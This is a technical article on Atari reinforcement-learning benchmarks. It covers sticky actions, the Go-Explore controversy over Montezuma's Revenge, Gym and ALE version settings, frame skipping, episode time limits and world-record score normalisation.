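Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST is an older algorithm that learns a weighted sum of hand-designed features describing the relative positions of patches of colour. All three trained for 50 million frames with a frame skip of 5 and the full list of 18 actions, both in the deterministic ALE and with a stickiness of 0.25. Scores are averaged over the last 100 episodes of training, across 24 runs each for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and 5 for DQN.

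| Game | Brute, *ς* = 0 | Brute, *ς* = 0.25 | Sarsa(λ), *ς* = 0 | Sarsa(λ), *ς* = 0.25 | DQN, *ς* = 0 | DQN, *ς* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

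In the deterministic games the Brute came first in Asterix and Space Invaders, with about twice DQN's score in each. It was already last in the other three. Freeway probably defeated it because the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road, and random moves seldom achieve that even once. With sticky actions, the Brute came last in all five games and lost 96% of its score in Asterix. It had trained with the noise too, so it had the chance to adapt. (The experimenters let it estimate probabilities from its visits to each branch.)

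Machado and colleagues conclude that the Brute was the only algorithm that sticky actions affected substantially. This seems right for DQN, whose score fell by 11% in Asterix and by 3% or less in Beam Rider and Freeway, and rose slightly in the other two games. Sarsa(λ), however, lost between 10% and 19% in every game except Freeway. Its drop from 723 to 583 in Space Invaders is far larger than chance would produce over 24 runs. One stated aim of sticky actions was to avoid harming agents that don't rely on determinism, and they met it only roughly. Sarsa(λ) may have exploited the determinism a little, or the delays may have made the game harder for it, but the experiment doesn't show which.

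Comparing a score from the deterministic ALE with one obtained under sticky actions is therefore fairly safe for an agent like DQN, at least in these games, but worthless for one like the Brute. A reader can't tell from the deterministic scores alone which kind of agent produced them.

### Other ways to add randomness

Before 2017, the most common of several other remedies was the no-op start, which DQN's developers used. Each episode begins with a random number of "do nothing" actions, usually up to 30. Most games have enemies or hazards that move on a timer, so each number gives a slightly different starting position. The agent keeps full control of its actions, but the game is deterministic from then on. With at most 30 no-ops there are 31 possible games, and a program like the Brute can memorise a good path through each. Machado and colleagues report that no-ops have no effect in Freeway.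 Hausknecht and Stone saw scores change there, but they allowed up to 499 no-ops, or eight seconds of waiting.

Human starts begin each episode from a position that a person reached in play. They test an agent in more varied situations, but the choice of positions can favour one agent over another, and scores from different positions aren't comparable. An agent can score up to 21 points in a full game of Pong, but fewer in a game that starts halfway through. After the start, the game is still deterministic, so an agent can still benefit from perfectly timed tricks, including one that exploits a bug in Q\*bert.

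Other methods add randomness throughout the episode. One replaces the agent's action with a random one with a small probability. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge, so a random action can kill an agent that chose every move correctly. Sticky actions are less harmful because the agent can anticipate them. As it approaches the edge, it can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the emulator is then very unlikely to keep repeating the old move until the character falls. Switching early would not help if actions were instead delayed by a random time, because the old move would continue until the delay ended.

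Random frame skips, which OpenAI built into Gym, make each action last for a random number of frames. They randomise only the game's timing, so they are the method most similar to sticky actions. But they force every agent to use frame skipping and prevent it from reacting to events while an action lasts. Another drawback is that each new action takes effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reactions. Because agents discount rewards per decision, random skips also make the discount per second random.

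### Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018, the question of what determinism permits became a public dispute over one game, Montezuma's Revenge. In the game, an explorer moves through an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Reaching the next reward often takes hundreds of precise actions, so random exploration almost never finds the rewards. In Machado and colleagues' benchmark with sticky actions, DQN averaged zero points after 200 million frames, and Sarsa(λ) averaged 574.

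The best results without human help came from agents given extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Random network distillation, an OpenAI method of this kind, averaged 11,347 points. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a similar method averaged 11,618 points over three runs after 2 billion frames. Both methods used sticky actions throughout training.

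A human demonstration made much higher scores possible. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reported a score of 74,500 for an agent that practised from positions in one recorded human game. Training began near the end of the recording, and the starting point moved a little further back whenever the agent could match the human's score from there. This "backward algorithm" by Salimans and Chen depends on restoring the emulator to chosen moments.

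In November 2018 a group at Uber AI Labs did away with the human. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced average scores of over 400,000. Go-Explore has two phases. The first searches a deterministic game and uses no neural network:

1. Sort game screens into "cells" by shrinking each to 11 by 8 grey pixels with very few shades. Screens that look the same at this resolution belong to the same cell.
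2. Keep an archive with the best known route to each cell and a saved copy of the emulator at that point.
3. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones such as those with few visits, and restore its saved copy.
4. Take random actions for 100 decisions. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one scores more, or scores the same in fewer steps.

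The result is a list of actions that works only when the game has no added randomness. The program could return to a cell by replaying the actions that led there, but restoring saved copies let it solve the first level 45 times faster. The second phase, called robustification, uses good lists from the first phase as demonstrations. It applies the backward algorithm with randomness switched on to train a neural network that plays from the screen.

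A second version of Go-Explore used what the group calls domain knowledge. Hand-written code read the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys from the screen, and Go-Explore used this information to define cells. The finished network did not receive it.

### How the scores changed with the test

The group had trained and tested its announced networks with up to 30 no-ops, which it took to be the standard test. Readers objected that the field had moved on to sticky actions. The group first tested its existing networks with sticky actions, then repeated the second phase with them. *Go-Explore*, published in January 2019, reported further runs with both kinds of randomness.

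| Date | Randomness in second phase | Randomness in test | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | No-ops | No-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| 3 December 2018 | No-ops | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| 12 December 2018 | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| January 2019 | Both | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 |

(The note of 3 December lists its two scores in the wrong order.)

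The second row is the most useful for comparing environments. The networks were the same as in the first row, but one lost 45% of its score and the other 85%. They had learned to cope with different starting positions but still relied on everything after the start happening as expected. In the later rows, training with the right kind of noise recovered most of the lost score, so sticky actions hadn't made the game itself unplayable.

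Human experts average 34,900 points, and the world record is 1,219,200. The best single Go-Explore run passed 18 million after the group removed the usual limit on playing time.

### What the critics objected to

Better scores under sticky actions did not settle the argument, because the critics objected mainly to how Go-Explore was trained. Researchers had introduced sticky actions and random frame skips to stop programs from exploiting determinism. Go-Explore exploited it in its first phase, which solved the hard part of the problem, and added noise only after it had a solution to imitate. The announcement's charts showed its scores beside those of agents that had faced randomness throughout and had never restored a saved game. The critics thought those agents were solving a different problem.

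Lehman and colleagues replied that there are indeed two problems, both worth solving. In the first, only the finished agent has to withstand randomness. Their main example is robotics. Learning on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so engineers train in simulators, which can be made deterministic. If that yields a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they see no reason to care how it was trained. In the second, no simulator exists, and the agent has to learn in a world it cannot rewind. They proposed a separate benchmark for each problem and conceded that random network distillation still had the best result on the second.

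They could also point out that access to the emulator doesn't make the game easy. UCT, a standard planning method that tries out moves in the emulator, had scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore's method of remembering places and returning to them was an advance, whatever one thinks of the comparison.

Later work suggests that the critics were right to treat randomness in training as a separate difficulty. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, an agent driven by curiosity, on the same game. It explored well without sticky actions, but with them, and with curiosity as its only reward, it stopped finding new rooms almost immediately. Adding the game's own points to the reward helped only slightly. This is probably because the agent seeks out what it fails to predict, and it can never learn to predict random repeats. A modified agent, BYOL-Hindsight, explored most of the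 rooms with and without sticky actions. Each setting had only three runs, but the differences were large.

The Go-Explore paper also describes a weakness in its method. Suppose an agent must cross a busy highway, and there is a bridge farther away. In a deterministic simulator, the first phase will eventually find a sequence of steps that gets the agent between the cars. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. The second phase then tries to train a reliable policy from a route that can't be followed reliably. More varied demonstrations may help, but the paper leaves open how often the problem occurs in practice.

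Its proposed remedy was to stop restoring saved games and train a network to travel to any cell on request, with noise present from the start. *First return, then explore*, the version that *Nature* published in 2021, kept the original method and added a variant of Go-Explore with such a network, which could handle randomness throughout training. The objection about determinism therefore applies to the 2018 and 2019 results, but not to that variant.

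A separate objection concerns domain knowledge. Gallouédec and Dellandréa argue in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* that Go-Explore can fail completely if the cells don't capture the right differences between situations. The original experiments support this. With shrunken screens as cells, Go-Explore found 22 rooms in Pitfall but no reward, probably because many different places in that game look almost the same. Even the version "without domain knowledge" had some help in Montezuma's Revenge, because its developers had searched for the picture size and number of shades that worked best.

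### Finding a solution and learning to play

"Solved Montezuma's Revenge" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | Randomness in training | Randomness in test | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program found a list of actions that scores well | No | No | Go-Explore's first phase | 57,439 |
| An agent learned to play, starting from such lists | In the second phase | Yes | Go-Explore's finished networks | 43,763 |
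| An agent learned to play amid randomness throughout | Yes | Yes | Contingency-aware exploration | 11,618 |

All three scores were achieved without domain knowledge. The first is the least meaningful as a measure of play. Of 100 runs, 57 completed the first level, and 51 of those got their highest score through a bug that keeps the explorer in a treasure room where new gems keep appearing. The group removed the routes that used this bug before the second phase.

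Turning a list of actions into a player was a substantial task. For the version without domain knowledge, this second phase took 4.35 billion frames on average, against 1.2 billion for the first. It succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single demonstration, and in all five attempts with ten. Salimans and Chen had similar trouble with human recordings. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), they report that the method needed careful tuning and that they found no settings that worked for Gravitar or Pitfall.

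In Pitfall, Go-Explore's first phase used domain knowledge to visit all 255 rooms and found routes that scored 70,264 points on average, but the second phase could not train a working policy from the full-length routes. It succeeded with shorter routes that scored about 35,800 points, and the resulting networks averaged 59,494 in noisy play, so they had evidently learned something that the demonstrations did not contain. The same happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where the demonstrations for the version with domain knowledge stopped at the end of level 3, but the trained networks completed 49.7 levels on average. The later levels differ from level 3 in little more than the timing of their hazards, though a memorised list of actions would have failed at the first change in timing.

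## What the version names of Gym's Atari games mean

Gym offers each Atari game under several names, and each name stands for a combination of settings. The most common names for Breakout are explained below, based on the Farama Foundation's documentation of the ALE.

| Name | Frame skip | Decisions per second | Stickiness | Default action set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 20 on average | 25% | Reduced |
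| Breakout-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 20 on average | 0 | Reduced |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 15 | 0 | Reduced |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 60 | 0 | Reduced |
| ALE/Breakout-v5 | 4 | 15 | 25% | Reduced |

The documentation gives the random frame skip as (2, 5), but the upper limit is excluded, so the skip is 2, 3, or 4.

For the older names, the number at the end sets the stickiness and the word in the middle sets the frame skip. Both words can mislead. "Deterministic" describes only the frame skip. BreakoutDeterministic-v0 holds every action for exactly four frames, but has a stickiness of 25%, so the game itself is random. (An older documentation page, Gym's *Atari*, gives zero for this family of names. The Farama Foundation's pages consistently give 25%, so the older page is probably wrong.)

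Researchers usually combine a "NoFrameskip" environment with a wrapper that does the skipping, so the agent acts less often than the 60 times a second the name suggests. The wrapper receives every frame and can merge the last two of each four to deal with flicker. BreakoutDeterministic-v4 has the same timing but returns only the last frame of each four, so a wrapper cannot merge neighbouring frames. This may be why NoFrameskip-v4 became, according to the ALE documentation, the most popular of the names.

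The Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page for Gymnasium gives a frame skip of 3 for SpaceInvadersDeterministic-v0 and -v4, where other games have 4. The likely reason is that the game's lasers vanish on every fourth frame. Version 5 uses 4 for this game too. The ALE's general table uses Adventure as its example, so the frame skip it lists for "Deterministic-v4" is wrong for Space Invaders.

A higher version number did not always mean a stricter test. According to the version history on the ALE's *SpaceInvaders* page, v4 removed sticky actions, and v5 brought them back and removed random frame skips. Moving from v0 to v4 therefore made it easier for an agent to succeed by memorising a list of actions. Plain Breakout-v4 still had random frame skips to disrupt a memorised list, but the Deterministic and NoFrameskip versions had no such randomness unless a wrapper added a random start.

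### The merger of 2021 and the cut of 2025

For its first five years, Gym ran Atari games on atari-py, a modified copy of the official ALE that fell behind the original. The split ended on 14 September 2021 with the release of ALE 0.7.0 and Gym 0.20.0. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, Gym 0.20.0 replaced atari-py with the ALE's own Python package.

The old names kept their settings after the merger, but the code underneath them was new. One change affected determinism. Before 2021, the ALE did not fully control the console state that some games use to seed their random-number routines, so a stickiness of zero did not guarantee identical games. According to the release post for version 0.7, the problem affected 20% of the supported games to varying degrees. The new version also added 28 games, including Pac-Man and Othello, and Gym users could reach these only through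 v5 names.

The v5 names were meant to put the recommendations of Machado and colleagues into practice. They begin with "ALE/", and keyword arguments replace the words in the middle. This line, for example, recreates the frame skip and stickiness of BreakoutDeterministic-v4:

`gymnasium.make("ALE/Breakout-v5", frameskip=4, repeat_action_probability=0.0)`

At first, v5 used a frame skip of 5 and the full action list. The maintainers dropped both settings after five months to match what most researchers had done since DQN, but Gym's old page still shows them. v5 still follows Machado and colleagues on sticky actions but no longer on the action list, although the documentation still says it follows their best practices.

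By 2025 the combinations of games, versions, skips and observation types had grown to 960 registered environments. According to the ALE documentation, version 0.11 cut them to 210, about two for each of the roughly one hundred games, by keeping only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 names. However, the Farama Foundation's release notes list the removal under version 0.11.1, from May 2025, and cover only the Deterministic and RAM names (the latter return the console's memory instead of the screen). The ALE's page for Space Invaders still lists SpaceInvaders-v0 and SpaceInvaders-v4.

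Anyone repeating an experiment on BreakoutDeterministic-v4 with a current release has to recreate the environment from keyword arguments. This is arguably an improvement, since the settings then appear in the code, but a mistake in them no longer causes an error message about a missing name.

### Skipping frames twice

Most researchers still wrap ALE/Breakout-v5 to shrink its picture and remove the colour. The standard wrappers date from when researchers commonly used NoFrameskip environments, and they also skip frames. The one in Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* skips 4 by default, and its documentation warns users to apply it only to NoFrameskip-v4 environments.

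If somebody ignores the warning, the wrapper calls the environment four times for each of the agent's decisions, and each call runs the game for four frames. Each decision then lasts 16 frames, or 0.27 seconds.

| | Skip of 4 | Skip of 4 applied twice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per second | 15 | 3.75 |
| Longest delay before the agent can react | 67 ms | 267 ms |
| Play covered by a stack of four images | 0.23 s | 0.88 s |
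| Weight of a reward 10 seconds ahead, at *γ* = 0.99 | 22% | 69% |
| Game frames in 10 million decisions | 40 million | 160 million |

The double skip also undermines frame merging. The wrapper receives only frames 4, 8, 12 and 16, and merges the last two. If the game draws an object only on odd-numbered frames, the object appears in neither and can stay invisible to the agent for the whole game. The double skip also lengthens the wait when the wrapper begins an episode with up to 30 "do nothing" actions. Each action now lasts four frames, so the wait can last two seconds instead of half a second.

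The error is hard to notice because nothing crashes and the agent still learns. A researcher who multiplies the number of decisions by four to get frames will also understate the amount of play by a factor of four. Passing `frameskip=1` when creating the v5 environment fixes this, and the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* does so in its example.

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) trained their agents with a double skip and disclosed it in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*. Their method adds a small reward to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, for actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes. Over 49 games, their agent's median human-normalised score was 148.4% after 10 million decisions per game, compared with a median of 82.0% for the published scores of ordinary PPO after 50 million.

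The new agent needed a fifth as many decisions in training but only 20% fewer game frames (160 million against 200 million). Pham and colleagues point this out, describing their table as comparing "fewer decisions under coarser control, not matched sample efficiency".

They also ran a fairer comparison on ten games, in which every agent had the same network and the same double skip. PPO averaged 142.7% without the extra reward and 146.6% with it. The difference between paired runs ranged from −43 to +51 percentage points, so the average gain of about 4 points is well within the variation between runs. The network mattered far more, since replacing a small, older one with a larger one raised plain PPO from 56.4% to 152.6% in one set of runs. The double skip doesn't bias these comparisons, because both sides used it.

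Acting only every 16 frames may, however, have affected another of Pham and colleagues' findings. They compared their agent with published scores for self-imitation learning, an older method that also reuses an agent's best episodes. Their agent was ahead by a median of 2.5 points on the 14 games where exploration is hard, but behind by 13.2 on the other 35, where the games it lost were mostly tests of quick reactions, such as Pong, Breakout and Boxing. They had expected this pattern because their extra reward ignores what is on the screen, though they treat the result as descriptive only. But the older agent acted every 4 frames, and acting every 16 would also hurt their agent in those games. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the published scores.

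### "v5" in EnvPool and in the ALE's own fast version

EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel to speed up training, also has a game called Breakout-v5, without the "ALE/" prefix. According to EnvPool's *Atari* documentation page, the game's settings follow NoFrameskip-v4 with the usual wrappers, not Gym's v5.

| Default setting | ALE/Breakout-v5 | EnvPool's Breakout-v5 |
|---|---|---|
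| Stickiness | 25% | 0 |
| Frame skip | 4 | 4 |
| Action set | Reduced | Reduced |
| Random "do nothing" actions at the start | None | Up to 30 |
| Fire button at the start | Left to the agent | Pressed automatically |
| Observation | One colour screen, 210 by 160 | Four grey screens, 84 by 84 |

Most of these differences are conveniences that a researcher would add to the ALE's version anyway. The difference in sticky actions matters more, because EnvPool's Breakout-v5 has randomness only at the start of each episode and so gives much less protection against memorised play.

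The fire button can also affect results. The ALE documentation lists Breakout as one of eight games that stay frozen until the player presses something. Breakout also freezes again after every lost life, so an agent that never learns to press fire scores zero in the ALE's version but gets to play the first ball in EnvPool's.

EnvPool has a note about the difference above its list of games, and users can set the stickiness to 25%. But if a results table gives only "Breakout-v5", readers can't be sure which library the researchers used, though the missing "ALE/" is a small clue.

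The ALE now has the same problem within its own package. Since April 2025 it has included AtariVectorEnv, a fast parallel version. When used directly, this class has a default stickiness of zero. It also clips rewards by default, so their sum is no longer in game points. A researcher who switches from ALE/Breakout-v5 to AtariVectorEnv for speed and changes nothing else gets a deterministic game and scores on a different scale. The Farama Foundation's guide lists both defaults.

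Some recent work uses settings that match none of the version names. *AtariBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models play, uses the ALE with the full action list, no sticky actions and a frame skip of 3. It reports a rate of 10 actions a second, based on an assumed ALE speed of 30 frames a second. At the console's 60 frames a second, the rate would be 20. The game also pauses while the model thinks, so slow models are not penalized. Because *AtariBench* lists each of its settings, readers can see that its scores belong in a separate table from v4 or v5 scores.

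### How much lower are scores on v5?

*Atari Benchmark*, the results page of the open-source algorithm library SLM Lab, gives the only overall estimate. Its expected scores on v5 are 10–40% lower than in older benchmarks on NoFrameskip-v4, and it describes Bowling and Skiing as much harder.

This is practical advice, and the page has no controlled comparison to support it. SLM Lab trained its agents only on v5, with four runs per game. The older benchmarks used other code, and SLM Lab tuned one learning parameter for each game, choosing from three values. Any of this could raise or lower the scores.

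Part of its explanation, which names three causes, is also doubtful: sticky actions, fixed frame skips and stricter rules for ending an episode. Agents on NoFrameskip-v4 normally had a fixed skip of 4 too, applied by the wrapper, and the ALE documentation does not list rules for ending an episode among the settings that distinguish the two names. That leaves sticky actions, which can lower an agent's performance according to the documentation, although it gives no figure.

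No sound published experiment seems to train one algorithm on both versions and change nothing else. The closest is Machado and colleagues' comparison of five games with and without sticky actions, though its frame skip of 5 and full action list match neither version exactly. In that comparison, DQN's score losses were mostly below SLM Lab's range, Sarsa(λ)'s were mostly within it, and the Brute's were far above it.

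The differences between v4 and v5 scores vary too much for a single percentage to convert one into the other. To compare an old agent with a new one, researchers have to run both under the same settings.

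## Time limits and the claim of superhuman Atari play

The cap on episode length is the number of frames after which the software stops a game even if the player is still alive. The two common caps are 18,000 frames (5 minutes of play), which Machado and colleagues used, and 108,000 frames (30 minutes), which most later work uses. At a frame skip of 4, the agent can make up to 4,500 decisions under the shorter cap and 27,000 under the longer one.

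A time limit on episodes affects an agent's score only if the agent survives long enough to reach it. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow for 200 million frames per game and recorded its scores after 5 minutes, 30 minutes, and with no limit.

| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| Up'n Down | 52,599 | 105,213 | 105,213 |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
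| Video Pinball | 96,345 | 656,572 | 2,197,678 |
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | Game never ended |

Rainbow's Breakout games ended within five minutes, so the time limit made no difference. In Atlantis the agent never lost, and it earned 6.6 times as many points in six times the playing time, so its score depended mostly on how long the software let it play. In 35 of the 61 games, the agent scored the same with a 5-minute limit as with no limit. Lifting the 30-minute limit changed the score in only four: Atlantis, Defender, Enduro and Video Pinball.

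A single game of this kind can still distort an average over the whole collection. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, introduced C51, an agent that predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of its mean. They first reported a mean human-normalised score of 1,010%, then corrected it to 701%. Their Atlantis episodes had run for more than 30 minutes, unlike those in the results they compared against. With the cap in place, the Atlantis score fell from 3.7 million to 841,075, and its normalised value from 22,824% to 5,199%. Spread over 57 games, that accounts for the entire drop of 309 points. The median stayed at 178%. (The usual formula gives 5,119% for the capped score. The published figure seems to omit the subtraction of the random score, which hardly affects the mean.)

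A cap can also hide differences between good agents. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists similar Atlantis scores for three quite different agents: 826,660 for Rainbow, 849,968 for IMPALA and 841,200 for LASER. C51's corrected score lies in the same narrow range. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that such agents have all reached the highest score possible in 30 minutes, so the remaining differences can't be used to compare their algorithms.

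### What a time limit does to learning

Time limits also affect training. Most algorithms keep an estimate *V*(*s*) of the discounted reward still to come from state *s*. After each step they move the estimate for the state they have just left towards a target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out what the target should be when the time limit is not part of the task:

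- at a termination, target = *r*;
- at a truncation, as at any ordinary step, target = *r* + *γV*(*s′*).

Using the estimate for the next state in this way is called bootstrapping. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and could do so forever. With *γ* = 0.99, the value of its state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent has learned this value and the time limit then stops the episode, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate doesn't change. An algorithm that treats the truncation as a termination uses a target of 1, which lowers the estimate as if the robot had fallen over.

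The size of the resulting error depends on how often this happens. If every moment looks the same to the agent and episodes last *T* steps, one update in *T* has the wrong target. The estimate then settles at

*V* = 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − 1/*T*)).

| Time limit in steps | Learned value (correct value: 100) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 34 |
| 300 | 75 |
| 1,000, the usual limit in MuJoCo tasks | 91 |
| 4,500, or 5 minutes of Atari | 98 |
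| 27,000, or 30 minutes of Atari | 99.6 |

The mistake is therefore serious in short robot tasks but nearly harmless in Atari games. Pardo and colleagues likewise suggest that agents do well on Atari without special treatment of time limits because the agents rarely reach those limits.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. No reward comes after the end, so a target of *r* is correct. But the agent needs to know how much time is left. The upright robot can expect 1 more point with one step to go, and a discounted total of 95 with 300 steps to go. An agent that can't observe the time left sees the same state in both cases and learns an average value.

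Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state task. The agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point, but it can't leave the second state and loses 1 point per step there until time runs out. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left does best never to jump.

They then trained PPO on 19 MuJoCo tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input, using ten random seeds. The extra input improved performance on several tasks. In Walker2d and Humanoid, PPO without it did as well at first but then levelled off, because an agent that falls less often reaches the time limit more often and so receives more contradictory targets. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), training without the extra input often broke down.

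In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, agents with a clock and a limit of 300 steps learned to throw themselves forward just before the end. This gained them some distance, and the fall carried no penalty because the episode was over.

A hopping robot should learn to keep going past the time limit used in training. To achieve this, Pardo and colleagues removed Gym's time-limit wrapper and bootstrapped whenever training reset the robot before it had fallen. An agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In Hopper and Walker2d, this method clearly beat standard PPO, including a version trained with the full limit of 1,000 steps. The paper presents these comparisons as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

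Their last experiment concerns experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, as DQN does. Zhang and Sutton had found in 2017 that a large store can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in one of the same grid worlds, with 30 seeds and a limit of 200 steps. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. They attribute the slowdown to old timeouts in the agent's memory, which become misleading as the agent improves and runs out of time in different places. In this task at least, the problem came largely from treating timeouts as real endings rather than from experience replay itself.

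### How Gym came to report two kinds of ending

For years, Gym made it easy to mistake timeouts for terminations because its `step` command returned a single signal, `done`, for both. According to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*, the time-limit wrapper in version 0.21 recorded timeouts under a separate key, `TimeLimit.truncated`, in a dictionary of extra information. Training code that didn't check that key treated every timeout as a termination.

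Gym 0.25 introduced separate values for termination and truncation, though users had to turn them on. The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* justify the change by stating that most deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect because they confused `done` with termination, but give no count to support this. Version 0.26 made the separate values the default (Farama Foundation, *v0.26.0 Release Notes*).

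A training program now starts a new episode if either value is true, but it stops bootstrapping only at a termination. The change does not correct old code automatically. A programmer who combines the two values into one `done` and passes that to the learning algorithm reintroduces the original error.

An environment's designer still has to decide whether a time limit is a termination or a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a limit that belongs to the task as a termination and says the observation should then include the remaining time. Limits that only stop an agent from wandering in circles forever are truncations.

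### SABER, a benchmark without a cap

Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that researchers should drop the time limit for Atari games. Their proposed standard, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement learning), keeps Machado and colleagues' recommendations on sticky actions, lives and action sets, and adds new rules on time.

| Parameter | SABER |
|---|---|
| Stickiness | 25% |
| Signal when the agent loses a life | Not allowed |
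| Action set | All 18 actions |
| Longest time without reward | 5 minutes (18,000 frames) |
| Longest episode | Unlimited (100 hours in practice) |
| Start of an episode | Same starting state, different random seeds |

The same rules apply in training and testing. Researchers report the mean score over 100 consecutive training episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so they cannot pick the best version of an agent afterwards.

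Researchers originally capped episode length because a few games might otherwise never end. Toromanoff and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the cap. In the tank game BattleZone, an emulator fault can leave the game in a state where nothing the player does earns points or ends the episode. They tried random actions for more than 20 hours of play without getting out. The fault occurred consistently in BattleZone and less often in Yars' Revenge, and a single occurrence could ruin a whole training run. They found it by chance and suspect other games have similar faults.

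The 5-minute limit on time without reward ends a frozen game but lets an agent that is still scoring play on. It also ends games in which the agent avoids playing. In Tennis, for example, random play loses many more points than it wins, so agents learn not to serve.

Fan objects to unlimited episodes and recommends a 30-minute cap, which requires an agent to score quickly as well as safely. Fan adds that an agent may circle forever in games such as Kangaroo. SABER's rule would not stop an agent that picks up a small reward on every lap. Toromanoff and colleagues found agents repeatedly collecting small rewards in Kangaroo and four other games. In their final Rainbow runs, however, the agent averaged 13,242 points in Kangaroo under all three time limits, so it did not circle endlessly there.

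Which of the two rules is better depends on what a researcher wants to compare. A 30-minute cap is reasonable for comparing agents with one another, except in games where they all reach the maximum score possible in that time. It is a poor basis for comparing agents with human records, some of which took several hours to set.

### From a games tester to the world record

Claims that agents play Atari games at a "superhuman" level usually mean that they beat DeepMind's games tester. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's score with the world record for each game, taken mostly from the website Twin Galaxies in July 2019. They found records for 58 of the 61 games. Their formula is

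score = (agent − random) / |record − random|,

so 0% is random play and 100% equals the record. In Breakout, random play earns 1.5 points, the tester earned 30.5 and the record is 864. Rainbow's 173 points are 591% of the tester's level but only 20% of the record. Over all the games, the median world record is about 4,400% on the old scale, where Rainbow's published median is about 200%.

The fall in Rainbow's median from 4.20% to 2.61% under Machado and colleagues' rules, mentioned earlier, is on this new scale. Both figures come from 30-minute evaluations, so the cap can't explain the difference. Part of it could come from the code, because Toromanoff and colleagues used their own implementation of Rainbow. However, they first tested the open-source program it was based on, using some games under the original conditions, and got consistent results. The gap between DQN and Rainbow is similar,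 but it comes from 5-minute evaluations, so it can only be roughly compared with this drop.

They also tested their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, which replaces C51's method of predicting the distribution of future reward with a more flexible one. The table shows both agents' scores under different time limits. "Records beaten" is the number of games in which the agent scored above 100%.

| Agent | Time limit | Median | Mean | Records beaten |
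|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Even without a time limit, both agents scored far below the records in a typical game. Removing the limit barely changed the medians, because most games end early. The means rose much more, largely because Toromanoff and colleagues treated an agent's score as infinite if it was still gaining points after 100 hours, and entered it as 200% of the record. Two such games, Atlantis and Defender, account for about nine tenths of the rise in Rainbow's mean after the 30-minute cap is lifted. Rainbow beat the record in those two games and one other, Up'n Down.

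Of the two endless games, Atlantis is the more convincing case. At its 30-minute scoring rate, Rainbow would pass the Atlantis record of 10.6 million points after about six hours. In Defender, it had 30,976 points after 30 minutes, against a record of 6 million. At its average pace between the fifth and thirtieth minutes, it would need about 200 hours to reach the record, twice as long as the test allowed. Counting this as double the world record seems hard to justify, because the agent had learned to survive but scored very slowly.

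Another fault affects games with very high scores. When the score in Asterix reaches a million, the counter rolls over to zero, and the ALE reports this as a reward of minus one million. A nearly perfect agent can then finish with any score between zero and a million, so a weaker agent may appear better. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They recommend ignoring any sudden, very large negative reward.

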